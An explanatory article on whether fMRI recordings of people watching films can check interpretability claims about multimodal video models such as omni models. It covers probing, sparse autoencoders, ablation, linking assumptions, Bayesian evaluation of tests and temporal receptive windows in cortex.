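# Using fMRI encoding models of film watching to check interpretability claims about multimodal video models

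## Brain scans, video models and the claims made about them

An fMRI encoding model is a regression that predicts fMRI recordings of a person's brain activity from a description of what the person saw or heard. Neuroscientists now often use the internal activity of an artificial neural network as that description. They show a film to people in a scanner, run the same film through a network that processes video, sound and speech, and predict the recordings from the network's activity. Interpretability researchers study the same internal activity to learn what the network represents and how it arrives at its answers. Their claims are hard to check using the network alone. If a claim about the network's internal activity implies something about how well that activity predicts brain recordings, the recordings might provide evidence for or against the claim.

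Suppose researchers are studying an omni model, a single network that takes in video, sound and text together. They find a feature, meaning a direction in the model's internal activity, that becomes active when a burglar trips an alarm or a forger's buyer turns out to be a policeman. They label it "a character's plan is going wrong" and claim that the model holds this information for about 20 seconds and uses it to answer questions about the plot. Each part of the claim could be wrong on its own. The feature might respond to tense music rather than failing plans. It might fade after three seconds. It might also have no effect on any answer, even if the label and the duration are right.

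### What the scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons consume more oxygen, and nearby vessels respond by delivering more oxygenated blood than the tissue needs. Oxygenated and deoxygenated blood have different magnetic properties, which the scanner detects as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. This signal follows incoming signals and local processing more closely than it follows the spikes neurons send to distant areas, according to *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*.

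The signal is also slow. It peaks about 5 to 6 seconds after a brief burst of neural activity and takes 12 to 15 seconds to return to its starting level, according to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*. In most brain areas it changes by only 0.5% to 1.5%, which is small relative to the noise. Because the signal fades slowly, a brain area that responded to a plot twist for only an instant would still show a raised signal eight or ten seconds later, so a long-lasting BOLD response does not by itself mean that the brain kept the information for long.

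An fMRI image divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue that usually measure several millimetres. A typical scan contains about 100,000 of them (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*). Many film studies average neighbouring voxels into larger units, or parcels. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025), a competition to predict brain responses to films, used 1,000 parcels for the whole brain. The time between successive images is the repetition time (TR), which is 1.49 seconds in the competition's recordings, the main film dataset in this field. At that rate, the BOLD response to an event on screen peaks three or four images later, and 20 seconds of film span about 13 images. Each voxel pools a great many neurons, so no voxel is likely to correspond neatly to one feature of a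 model.

### From film to vectors

A multimodal video model is a neural network that processes video together with sound, text or both. *OmniScope* (2026) distinguishes vision-language models, which handle only pictures and text, from omni models, which combine sight, sound and text in one network. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how a recent omni model takes in a film. Software picks out individual frames and converts the soundtrack into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A neural network called a vision encoder turns patches of each frame into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. An audio encoder turns the spectrogram into vectors too, one for roughly every 160 milliseconds of sound. Text, such as a question or a transcript of the dialogue, is split into word pieces, each with its own vector.

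All these units are tokens. Twenty seconds of soundtrack produce about 125 audio tokens, and a video with its sound typically produces 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, according to *OmniZip* (2025). The model arranges them in one sequence that keeps sound and picture together. Qwen2.5-Omni, an earlier model in the same family, groups them into 2-second chunks, according to *OmniSIFT* (2026). Qwen3.5-Omni also inserts the time in seconds, as text, before each stretch of video.

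The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds two things to every token's vector (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026, *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*). The first comes from attention and is a weighted mixture of information from that token and earlier ones. The second comes from a small network that works on each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next word piece, and it builds an answer by repeating the whole procedure.

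The model therefore has a vector for every token at every layer, and both interpretability and brain prediction use these vectors. Attention lets a vector include information from earlier in the film. For example, the vector for a frame of a man staring into an empty safe can include information from the phone call he made 20 seconds before. Attention also makes the word "holds" in the example ambiguous. The feature might stay active on every token for 20 seconds, or it might be active only at the twist, and the model might retrieve it through attention when asked a question. In the second case, the vectors from ten seconds after the twist could contain no trace of the feature, even though the model could still answer correctly.

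Many brain-prediction studies don't use an omni model. They use separate networks for pictures, sound and text, and combine the outputs only at a late stage. TRIBE, the Meta AI entry that won the Algonauts competition, works this way, while the teams in second and fourth place included Qwen2.5-Omni among their networks. Scotti and Tripathy, whose team came fourth, conclude in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025) that features from all the modalities were essential but intrinsically multimodal models were not.

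The difference between the two designs matters more for interpretability than their scores suggest. The part of TRIBE that combines sight, sound and speech learned to do so from the brain recordings, so its success isn't evidence of how any video model combines them. An omni model already combines them before any brain data is used, so only that design can test a claim like the one in the example.

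### Four tools for looking inside a model

Probing can test only for concepts that researchers choose in advance, such as a failing plan. They carefully label which scenes contain one, then train a small classifier to tell those scenes from the rest using only the model's vectors. If the classifier succeeds on new scenes, the vectors contain information that correlates with failing plans.

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts. It is a small network trained to represent each vector with a few active features out of a very large number, and to rebuild the original vector from them. People then look at the inputs that activate a feature most and name it. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) turned vectors of 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which exactly 64 were active at a time.

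Naming a feature is the weak step. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in the image model CLIP that was active for Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, and inactive for Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag. A feature in another image model, DINOv2, also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most strongly were of lamps. A label such as "a character's plan is going wrong" needs to be checked in the same way, by looking at what activates the feature most strongly.

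Sparse autoencoders also lose information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that when researchers replaced internal activity in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. With video, an autoencoder can also make features less stable from frame to frame. Dokme and Vishwanath measured the correlation between a feature's activity in one frame and its activity in the next. It was 0.435 for the original DINOv2 vectors and 0.277 after a standard sparse autoencoder, a fall of 36%. They attribute the fall to the hard limit of 64 features, which the autoencoder picks afresh for every patch of every frame. A feature for a hand pushing an object can therefore vanish for a frame or two and then return. When they added a training term that rewards consistency over time,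 the correlation could rise to 0.462, above that of the original vectors. The autoencoder, as well as the omni model, could therefore affect a measured duration of 20 seconds, making it either too short or too long.

Attribution estimates how much one quantity inside a model, or one part of the input, contributed to a later quantity in the model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this to features by multiplying a feature's activity by the strength of its path to a later feature, in a simplified, linear version of the model. The results form a graph of which features contribute to which others. In the example, such a graph could show whether the failing-plan feature depends on the soundtrack or the dialogue. Many attribution methods use approximations that hold only for small changes, and some have produced results that did not depend on the model.

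Ablation is the most direct of the four tools. Researchers remove a feature or an input, run the model again and see what changes. Stevens and colleagues, for instance, set a single sparse feature to a new value, rebuild the vector, add back what the autoencoder failed to capture, and compare the model's output before and after. If removing the failing-plan feature makes answers about the plot worse but doesn't affect answers about the furniture, there is good support for the claim that the model uses the feature. However, ablation can put the model into a state that never arises in normal operation, which alone may cause odd behaviour.

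### Present in the model, or used by it

Probing shows that information is present in a model's vectors, but not that the model uses it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues stressed this point in 2021 and proposed removing the information and measuring how the model's behaviour changed. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that how well a probe reads a property is not necessarily correlated with how much the property matters to the task.

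An audio-visual model can hold information about a sound that it fails to use when describing a video. Selvakumar and colleagues took 500 videos and gave half of them the wrong soundtrack, so that a viewer might see a helicopter and hear a crying baby. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe what it saw and heard, and a language model graded the descriptions against captions written by people. For sound, the descriptions scored 60% on the normal videos and 23% on the mismatched ones. But when the researchers decoded the vectors of the audio tokens inside the model, they recovered the sounds with a score of 61.4%. The size of the gap is approximate, because grading single decoded words is slightly different from grading full descriptions. In a further experiment that does not depend on this comparison, the team prevented the words the model was generating from drawing on the video tokens. Doing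 this in the last layers restored much of the lost accuracy about sound, which indicates that the video had been overriding audio information the model already held.

A model can also lose information between its components. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell a film clip from the same clip in reverse, which people do correctly 89.2% of the time. A probe on the video encoder InternVideo2 reached 81.1%, but the full video-language model from the same family scored 50.0%, which is chance, even after training on the task. The team traced much of the failure to the projector, the component that converts the encoder's vectors into tokens for the language model. With a projector that kept the frames in order, accuracy rose to 95.1%. A claim that "the model" contains some information should therefore state which component contains it.

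A model can also use information that a probe can barely read, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the model does not use that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in networks that count objects in pictures, some middle-layer vectors influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, the probe could read the count clearly from vectors of the same kind, but those vectors had no influence on the answer.

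The problem is subtler with stories. A language model's vectors may contain information about a coming event because the model is preparing for it, or only because the same information helps predict the next word. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) draws this distinction. The failing-plan feature might exist because it helps predict the next line of angry dialogue, and the model might use something else to answer questions about the plot. Ablations also need careful interpretation. When Dokme and Vishwanath removed the ten most heavily weighted features from one of their autoencoders, action-recognition accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points, while removing ten random features did not reduce it. But they measured the accuracy of a classifier they had trained on the features, so the result shows what that classifier relied on, not what the video model itself would have used.

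### Why films

An encoding model is like a probe that predicts brain activity instead of labels. Using part of a film, researchers learn how the activity of each voxel or parcel varies with the vectors of the model under study, allowing for the delay of the BOLD signal. They then predict the activity for film that was not used in the fitting. The correlation between prediction and recording is the prediction score. Dupré la Tour and colleagues hold that if this score is reliably above zero, one may conclude that some of the information in the vectors is also present in that part of the brain. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies, 22 of which used encoding models.

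Films are an appealing test because the person and the model can receive the same input, so researchers don't have to invent a task that suits both. Gifford and colleagues provide the frames, the sound and a transcript with the time of each word for the films their volunteers watched in the scanner. Films also contain the kinds of events the claims are about, such as a plan going wrong over many seconds, shown through a face, a line of dialogue and a change in the music. A series of still photographs would show little of that. Features from multimodal models can predict brain activity recorded during films. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) used machine-written scene descriptions, visual features and emotional ratings to predict activity in 66 people as they watched films.

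A video model and a person in the scanner do not get exactly the same input. Qwen3.5-Omni accepts about 400 seconds of high-definition video at one frame per second, less than a third of a sitcom episode, while the person watches continuous motion and remembers last week's episode. Films are also so rich that many of their features change together. When a plan fails on screen, the music usually darkens and the camera moves in on a face, so a feature that tracked only the music could predict many of the same brain responses as one that tracked the plan.

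An encoding model also has the main limitation of a probe. It works on vectors that researchers have copied out of the network, and its score would be the same whether or not the network went on to use them. Brain data may therefore provide evidence about what the failing-plan feature represents and how long it lasts, but testing whether the video model uses the feature to answer questions still requires an experiment on that model.

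## Turning an interpretability claim into a prediction about brain data

The claim about the failing-plan feature combines several smaller claims, and brain recordings bear on each differently. Most interpretability claims about video models concern what a feature means, how a model combines sight, sound and speech, how much of the past it keeps, or what it uses to produce its answers. None of these claims is about brains, so researchers need a linking assumption that connects a claim about a model to an expected pattern in brain recordings. For example, the claim that a feature stands for a failing plan leads to a prediction only if researchers assume that some part of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, also responds to failing plans. If the prediction fails, either the claim or the linking assumption may be wrong.

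### What a feature means

Tjitrahardja (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, looked for features in V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained without captions to predict hidden parts of a video. The clips were eight seconds long and filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. Half of them showed an object changing physically, for instance in shape or texture, and annotators had marked the frame where the change began. Tjitrahardja trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, took the ten whose activity rose most around that frame, and watched five clips for each. Five features seemed to have a recurring subject, most clearly a hand shifting its grip on an object or moving it, while the other five remained ambiguous.

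This is weak evidence for a label. Tjitrahardja chose clips in which the feature peaked near the change, so the clips cannot show what else activates it. Across 1,000 clips, the time of a feature's peak was barely correlated with the time of the change, and the strongest rank correlation for any feature was 0.15.

If a feature represents hands handling objects, its activity should help predict responses in brain areas that respond to hands handling objects. The linking assumption is that such areas exist and that their responses are large enough to detect in a voxel. But a feature for "something moving in the middle of the picture" might predict the same areas, so a prediction score above zero is only weak evidence for the label. The hand feature should also predict these areas better than plain motion does, including in scenes where a hand regrips something at the edge of the frame. For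 the failing-plan feature, the most useful test would be scenes where a plan fails while cheerful music plays, because the music doesn't signal the failure.

A broad label allows a more demanding test. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoon drawings of crashes. If the feature represents crashes in general, and some brain area responds to crashes in general, then an encoding model fitted to that area's responses to live-action crashes should also predict its responses to cartoon ones.

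Claims about meaning can also concern a whole layer. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on each layer of V-JEPA 2 to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes. Accuracy stayed near 50% for roughly the first third of the layers, jumped to between 85% and 95%, then declined towards the output. The direction of an object's motion became readable at the same depth as the jump, but its speed was readable from the earliest layers. Joseph and colleagues point out that sensitivity to speed also comes first in the primate visual system. This suggests that layers after the jump should predict activity in direction-sensitive brain areas better than layers before it, on the linking assumption that the order of the layers matches the order of processing in the cortex.

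The claim about the model is not quite settled. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that on another benchmark V-JEPA 2 scored 51.6% a quarter of the way through its layers and 86.3% at the final layer, with no sign of the decline. To compare depth in the model with position in the cortex, researchers would therefore have to show that they find the same depth with more than one test of physics.

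### How a model combines sight, sound and speech

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, traced how audio and visual information moved through Qwen2.5-Omni as it answered multiple-choice questions about videos of people talking. They used attention knockout, which stops one set of tokens from attending to another in a few layers at a time. If this lowers the probability of the model's answer, the blocked path carried information that the answer depended on. Audio and video tokens exchanged information in the early to middle layers, mainly for questions that required matching a voice to a person or an action. In the middle layers, both passed information to the question tokens, which passed it in the late layers to the final token, where the answer forms.

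Attention weights alone would have led to a different conclusion. The final token suddenly attends strongly to the video at layer 31, but blocking that connection from layer 31 through the last layer left accuracy unchanged at 42.24%.

Selvakumar and colleagues had placed the combining much deeper in the same model, using a task in which it described videos freely. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the deep layers may only have looked important because of such uninformative attention. That can't be the whole explanation, because the descriptions changed when Selvakumar and colleagues blocked connections in the deep layers. The difference in task seems more likely to matter, since a model writing a long description can attend to the video again for each new word, while a multiple-choice answer is a single letter.

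Vectors from a model that received picture and soundtrack at once should predict activity in brain areas that respond to sight and sound together, and should do so better than concatenated vectors from separate runs on the picture and the soundtrack. The linking assumption is that the cortex combines the two similarly enough to the model for a regression to detect it. Only part of the claim by Suharitdamrong and colleagues can be tested this way. The exchange between audio and video tokens might have a counterpart in someone watching a film, but the route through the question tokens has none, because nobody asks the viewer a question during the film.

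### How much of the past a model keeps

Attention knockout can also test claims about context. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) distinguishes between blocking attention from text to video, between frames, and between patches within a frame. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) blocked attention between frames in the first half of the layers of a LLaVA-NeXT model that they had trained on video. On questions the model had answered correctly before the knockout, accuracy fell by 18.0% for changes of scene and by 60.8% for counting moving objects. In one case, the model correctly described a person standing up before the knockout but described the person sitting down after it.

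This shows that the model relied on earlier frames, but it doesn't give a duration in seconds. The model saw eight frames per video, and they could be one second or ten seconds apart.

A model might also retain what happened but not the order. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that shuffling the frames barely changed the scores of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several other models on common benchmarks. *Moment-Video* (2026), which tests newer models with questions about brief events, found that shuffling lowered the scores of a Qwen, an Intern and a Gemma model by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 percentage points. Removing the frames that showed the key event lowered them by 15.0, 7.7 and 10.7 points. Both the models and the questions differ between the two studies, so it is hard to tell whether newer models are better at retaining order or whether the older benchmarks rarely required it. A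 claim about context should at least specify whether the model retains what happened, the order or both.

How much past video is useful to a model also varies within a single model family. In *A Simple Baseline for Streaming Video Understanding* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best with the latest 16 frames, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B did best with the latest 4.

To get a brain prediction, researchers can vary how much of the preceding film the model receives. Each brain area has a temporal receptive window, the length of preceding input that affects its present response. If the failing-plan feature holds its information for 20 seconds, extending the model's input from 5 to 20 seconds should raise the prediction score in areas with long windows and make little difference in areas with windows of about a second. The linking assumption is that the score rises because the model has kept the same information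 as the brain area. But the score could also rise because features computed over longer stretches of film change more slowly, which makes them better at predicting the slow BOLD signal.

### What a model uses

Kim and colleagues also tried to isolate the connections their model needs. They used the knockout results to choose 42% of its attention connections and removed the rest. Accuracy on a benchmark of temporal questions fell from 51.5% to 51.2%, compared with a fall to 40.1% when they kept a random 42%. So the chosen connections are nearly sufficient for those questions.

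A result like this yields a prediction about the brain only with a strong extra premise. One candidate is that training and human experience both favour information that is useful for following a scene. If so, features whose removal harms the model's answers should predict cortical responses better than equally active features whose removal does no harm. This is the weakest of the four linking assumptions. Learning to predict the next word makes quite different demands from cooking, walking and dealing with other people, so a network and a person may well come to rely on different information about the same scene.

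Similar activity can also come from different mechanisms. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and pushed some of them to develop neurons that specialise in a single digit. Both kinds of network reached about 98.5% accuracy, and the standard measures of similarity between networks did not distinguish them. But the specialised networks used more separate pathways for each digit, and on heavily blurred digits they scored 28.2%, against 31.8% for the others. An fMRI prediction score differs from these similarity measures, but it has the same limitation because it too depends only on activity.

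### When use and prediction come apart

A feature may or may not predict cortical responses, regardless of whether the model uses it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives a plausible example of each.

| | The feature predicts the cortex | The feature does not predict the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| **The model uses the feature** | Who is speaking, in a question about the speaker | The evidence so far for answer B in a multiple-choice question |
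| **The model does not use the feature** | A baby's cry that the model hears but leaves out of its description | Faint flicker from video compression |

An experiment on the model can determine the row, and brain recordings can determine the column. The row and column can't be reliably inferred from each other, because cases in the bottom left and top right cells are not rare.

The crying baby example comes from the mismatched videos of Selvakumar and colleagues, but they found something similar in ordinary videos. When they kept the words of a description from drawing on the audio tokens, the score for describing sounds fell by only about 10%, apparently because the model was inferring the sounds from the picture. The sound and picture in a film also usually match, so the vectors for its soundtrack could predict responses in the auditory cortex very well while having little effect on what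 the model writes about the film.

Unused information is also common in models that handle still images. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, and trained a probe to detect whether the correct answer was present in the models' vectors. They estimate that it was present in 84.4% of the cases where LLaVA answered wrongly and 70.0% of those where Qwen2.5-VL did. After allowing for errors by the probe, they put the shares at no less than 77.5% and 61.0%. An encoding model that used these vectors would therefore have had access to the correct answer in most of the cases where the models got it wrong.

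The top right cell can arise because the model's task differs from the viewer's. In a further experiment, Suharitdamrong and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni to match several pictures and sounds by choosing between lettered options. Evidence accumulated at the tokens for the letters, which competed with one another. When the team stopped the wrong letters' tokens from influencing the final token, the right answer became more probable. The model needs these letter features for its task, but a person watching a film has no letters to choose between.

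fMRI can also miss information that the cortex does contain. Joseph and colleagues found neurons in V-JEPA 2 that each prefer one direction of motion and together cover the full circle, and they note that primates have a similar arrangement. A voxel that pooled equal numbers of neurons for every direction would give the same response whichever way an object moved. A feature for direction might then predict almost nothing in that voxel, although the model and the brain represent direction in much the same way.

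### What makes a check independent

In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the human brain as an independent reference for omni models, but accept that a high prediction score does not show that model and brain share a mechanism. "Independent" could mean that the check uses separate data, rests on separate assumptions, or has separate causes of error. A check can be independent in one of these senses but not in another.

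Separate data are recordings that played no part in training the model or in finding and naming the feature. Zhang and colleagues labelled eight-second stretches of the sitcom *Friends* with the brain network that responded most strongly, had another model write matching questions, and used the questions to train new components for omni models. Those recordings can no longer provide an independent check on the components. The team sensibly tested whether the components improved accuracy on benchmarks unrelated to the recordings.

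Two checks can share an assumption that is hard to see. Dokme and Vishwanath measured how consistently each sparse feature responds to similar clips. When they used each model's own vectors to decide which clips were similar, features from the video model VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and features from DINOv2 about 0.36. When they used CLIP to judge similarity for both models, both scored about 0.68. The apparent difference in interpretability therefore depended on how they judged similarity. Brain data avoid this problem, but an encoding model and a linear probe usually both assume that a weighted sum of the video model's activity is enough to read out the information. If the information takes a more complicated form, both will miss it.

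Two checks can use separate data and assumptions and still go wrong for the same reason. Suppose people name the failing-plan feature after watching clips in which tense music plays when plans fail, and the film shown in the scanner has the same pairing. If the feature actually responds to tense music, its label is wrong, but it would still predict activity in brain areas that respond when plans fail. The brain test would then appear to confirm the label, because the pairing of tense music with failing plans had produced both errors.

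A broader version of this worry is that models learn from material people made. People wrote the captions and scripts, and they filmed and edited the scenes to hold other people's attention. A model trained on this material may resemble the brain partly because human perception shaped the data. Zhang and colleagues start from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that very different networks converge on the same representation of reality. Resemblance to the brain would fit that hypothesis, but it would fit equally well if the model had learned a human representation of reality from human-made data. This worry applies somewhat less to V-JEPA 2 because it learns without captions, although people still chose what to film.

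Brain data can still help check a label despite the common cause, because a model that learned about failing plans from scripts still represents failing plans. But "tension", "conflict" and "someone looks worried" are also human categories, and features for any of them would probably predict activity in some of the same brain areas, so the common cause makes it easier for a wrong label to pass the check.

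### How much a passed test should change belief

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher thinks the failing-plan label has an even chance of being right, a prior probability of 0.5. The test is whether the feature predicts a certain brain area, and 80% of true labels would pass it. Because so many features of a film change together, 60% of false labels would pass too. The probability that the label is right, given a pass, is

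(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57.

The expensive fMRI study has raised the probability that the researcher's label is true from 0.50 to 0.57. If a better test passed only 20% of false labels, the probability would rise to 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. True labels pass both tests equally often, so the whole improvement comes from rejecting more false ones. The likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate for true labels divided by the pass rate for false labels, is 1.33 for the weak test and 4 for the better one.

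| True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The last row fits claims like the one about direction of motion, where the model might well have the feature but fMRI would probably miss it. Most true claims of this kind fail the test, so a failure lowers belief in the claim only from 0.50 to 0.47. All these pass rates are invented, and nobody knows the rates for real claims well. Researchers can estimate how often false claims pass by running the same test on features they know are wrong, such as features from an untrained network.

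Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions have different sources of error. Passing five independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise belief from 0.50 to about 0.81, slightly more than one pass on the better test. But if all five tests use films in which the music turns dark whenever a plan fails, a feature that responds to dark music and passes one test will probably pass the others, so belief should stay only a little above 0.57. One film in which cheerful music plays when plans fail could provide stronger evidence than all five.

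## Measuring how far back in time each brain area integrates

If the failing-plan feature holds its information for 20 seconds, it should help predict activity in brain areas with long temporal receptive windows. Researchers identify these areas by changing the order of a film or story and looking for where the change disrupts the response. A raw recording isn't enough, because the BOLD signal stays raised for many seconds after even a momentary neural response.

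*Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows* (Lerner, Honey and colleagues, 2011) explains these windows by analogy with vision. A neuron in an early visual area responds to only a small patch of the visual field, while neurons in later areas combine information from many such patches. Lerner and colleagues asked whether the cortex has a similar arrangement in time.

### Comparing viewers with each other

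The method needs to measure how strongly a film drives a brain area without specifying what in the film drives it. Intersubject correlation does this by comparing brain activity across viewers. *Neurocinematics* (Hasson, Landesman and colleagues, 2008) describes the group's first study of this kind, in which five people watched the opening 30 minutes of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. In about 45% of the cortex, activity rose and fell similarly in all five. There was no such correlation when people lay in darkness or watched different parts of the film, so the shared activity must have come from the film.

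The usual formula averages the correlations between all pairs of viewers:

r̄ = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ r_ij, summed over all pairs i < j

Here N is the number of viewers, and r_ij is the correlation between the recordings of viewers i and j in the same voxel. With 12 viewers there are 66 pairs. Kauppi, Pajula and Tohka (2014), in *A versatile software package for inter-subject correlation based analyses of fMRI*, prefer this version because it estimates the correlation in the wider population. Lerner and colleagues instead correlate each person's recording x_k with the average recording of everyone else:

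r̄ = (1/N) × Σ corr(x_k, average of all x_i with i ≠ k), summed over all k

The second formula usually gives higher correlations, because averaging reduces noise. If every pair among 12 viewers correlated at 0.20 and the rest of each recording were independent noise, one viewer would correlate at about 0.38 with the average of the other eleven. The choice of formula makes little difference when researchers use the same one to compare two versions of a film, but it matters when they apply a fixed threshold.

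Successive fMRI images also resemble each other, so standard tests underestimate how easily two unrelated recordings can correlate by chance. Kauppi and colleagues therefore shift each person's recording in time by a random amount, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this many times. They count the real correlation as significant only if it exceeds nearly all the correlations from the shifted recordings.

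### Shuffling the film

*A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008) introduced temporal receptive windows using silent films. Hasson and colleagues marked every shot in Charlie Chaplin's *The Adventurer* and *City Lights*, then shuffled the films in pieces of three lengths: single shots of about 4 seconds, runs of three or four shots (about 12 seconds), and runs of eight to ten shots (about 36 seconds). Each scrambled version contained the same shots as the original. The team showed every version twice and correlated the responses to the two showings, so the study mainly measured reliability across repetitions rather than across viewers.

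The primary visual cortex and a nearby motion-sensitive area responded reliably at every level of scrambling. Areas that respond to faces, places and objects needed about 12 seconds of intact film to respond reliably. The superior temporal sulcus, a long groove on the side of the brain, and the precuneus, on the inner surface towards the back, also needed about 12 seconds. The lateral sulcus, the frontal eye field and the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, needed about 36 seconds.

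Lerner and colleagues repeated the experiment with a seven-minute story told on stage. They made separate versions by shuffling its 608 words (averaging 0.7 seconds each), its 69 sentences (7.7 seconds) or its 11 paragraphs (38.1 seconds), and another by playing it backwards. Fifteen people took part, and each version had usable recordings from 11 of them. Early auditory cortex responded reliably even to the backward story. Progressively closer to the temporoparietal junction, areas responded reliably only when words, then sentences, then paragraphs were intact. The medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, responded reliably only to the whole story in order.

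The precuneus seems to have a window of about 12 seconds in the silent films and, by Lerner and colleagues' estimate, more than 30 seconds in the story. These results are compatible because a scrambling study can only place a window between two of the segment lengths it used. In the story, the precuneus responded reliably when paragraphs of 38.1 seconds were shuffled but not when sentences of 7.7 seconds were, so its window could be anywhere between those lengths.

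The order of areas is also less certain within the language system. The exact position of language regions varies from person to person, so a map that compares people at the same coordinates may mix different regions together. *No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows* first located each participant's language regions with a separate task, then used the scrambled-story method and found no detectable difference among the regions. Lerner and colleagues had found the same gradient in seven individual listeners, but they compared each listener with the average of the others at matching coordinates, so those maps could still mix regions. The contrast between early auditory cortex and the temporoparietal junction is better supported than any ordering of the language regions between them.

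### Putting the responses back in order

If scrambling a film makes an area's responses less reliable, this suggests that the area needs material that makes sense over time, but it doesn't directly show how far back the area's input reaches. Every viewer sees the same scrambled film, so an area that simply averaged the brightness of the last 30 seconds would receive the same input in every viewer. Its responses would be reliable however finely researchers cut the film, despite its 30-second window.

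In a second, more direct test, Lerner and colleagues cut up the recordings made during the scrambled story, put the pieces back in the story's original order, and correlated the result with the response to the intact story. If an area's response to a sentence does not depend on what came before it, the two should match. They had to leave out sentences shorter than 6 seconds, 46% of the total, because the BOLD signal blurs such short pieces together. They also had to allow for the signal's delay. *Beyond the canonical HRF* (2026) found with films that this delay differs between brain networks.

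In early auditory cortex, the reordered responses matched the intact ones in every condition. In the posterior superior temporal gyrus, just above the sulcus, the response to a sentence was much the same whether it came in its original place or after a random sentence. At the temporoparietal junction, the reordered responses matched only for paragraphs, and in the medial prefrontal cortex they did not match in any condition.

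Segment length and window are different quantities in this test. In a segment of L seconds, an area with a window of W seconds has its whole window intact only after the first W seconds, so the window is intact for (L − W) / L of the segment. For a 20-second window, that share is 48% in a 38.1-second paragraph and zero in a 7.7-second sentence. An area with a 20-second window could therefore match fairly well on paragraphs even though about half of each paragraph had the wrong preceding context.

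### Attention and comprehension

Scrambling also makes a film harder to follow. If viewers stop trying and think about different things, some areas could lose reliability for reasons unrelated to how far back they integrate. *The Arrow of Time* (Carvalho and Kriegeskorte, 2008), a commentary on the silent-film study, suggests that higher areas may disengage from a film that makes no sense and continue with their own activity. *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences* (Fairhall, Albi and Melcher, 2014) reports two experiments in which difficulty rose abruptly when clips were scrambled at a scale of 2 to 3 seconds. Researchers who compare one-second and ten-second segments could mistake this abrupt rise for a difference in integration windows.

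Hasson (2025) recalls in *Uncovering a Timescale Hierarchy by Studying the Brain in a Natural Context* that the silent-film study met with objections and went through more than ten rounds of revision before it was published, during which the team added control experiments. Hasson and colleagues report that viewers' eye movements were highly correlated during both forward and backward films, which suggests that people were still watching the backward ones. But people can look at the same part of a screen while thinking about different things.

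Lerner and colleagues add that scrambling did not reduce the size of the fluctuations in any area they examined, even where it greatly reduced reliability. Carvalho and Kriegeskorte interpret a similar result from the silent films in the opposite way. They would expect activity in a disengaged area to stay just as strong but no longer follow the film. The size of the response therefore can't show whether an area had disengaged.

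Better evidence comes from playing the story's sentences in random order. The posterior superior temporal gyrus responded to the sentences much as it did in the intact story, while the temporoparietal junction did not respond reliably. If people had stopped listening, the posterior superior temporal gyrus would probably not have responded this way, so general inattention is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

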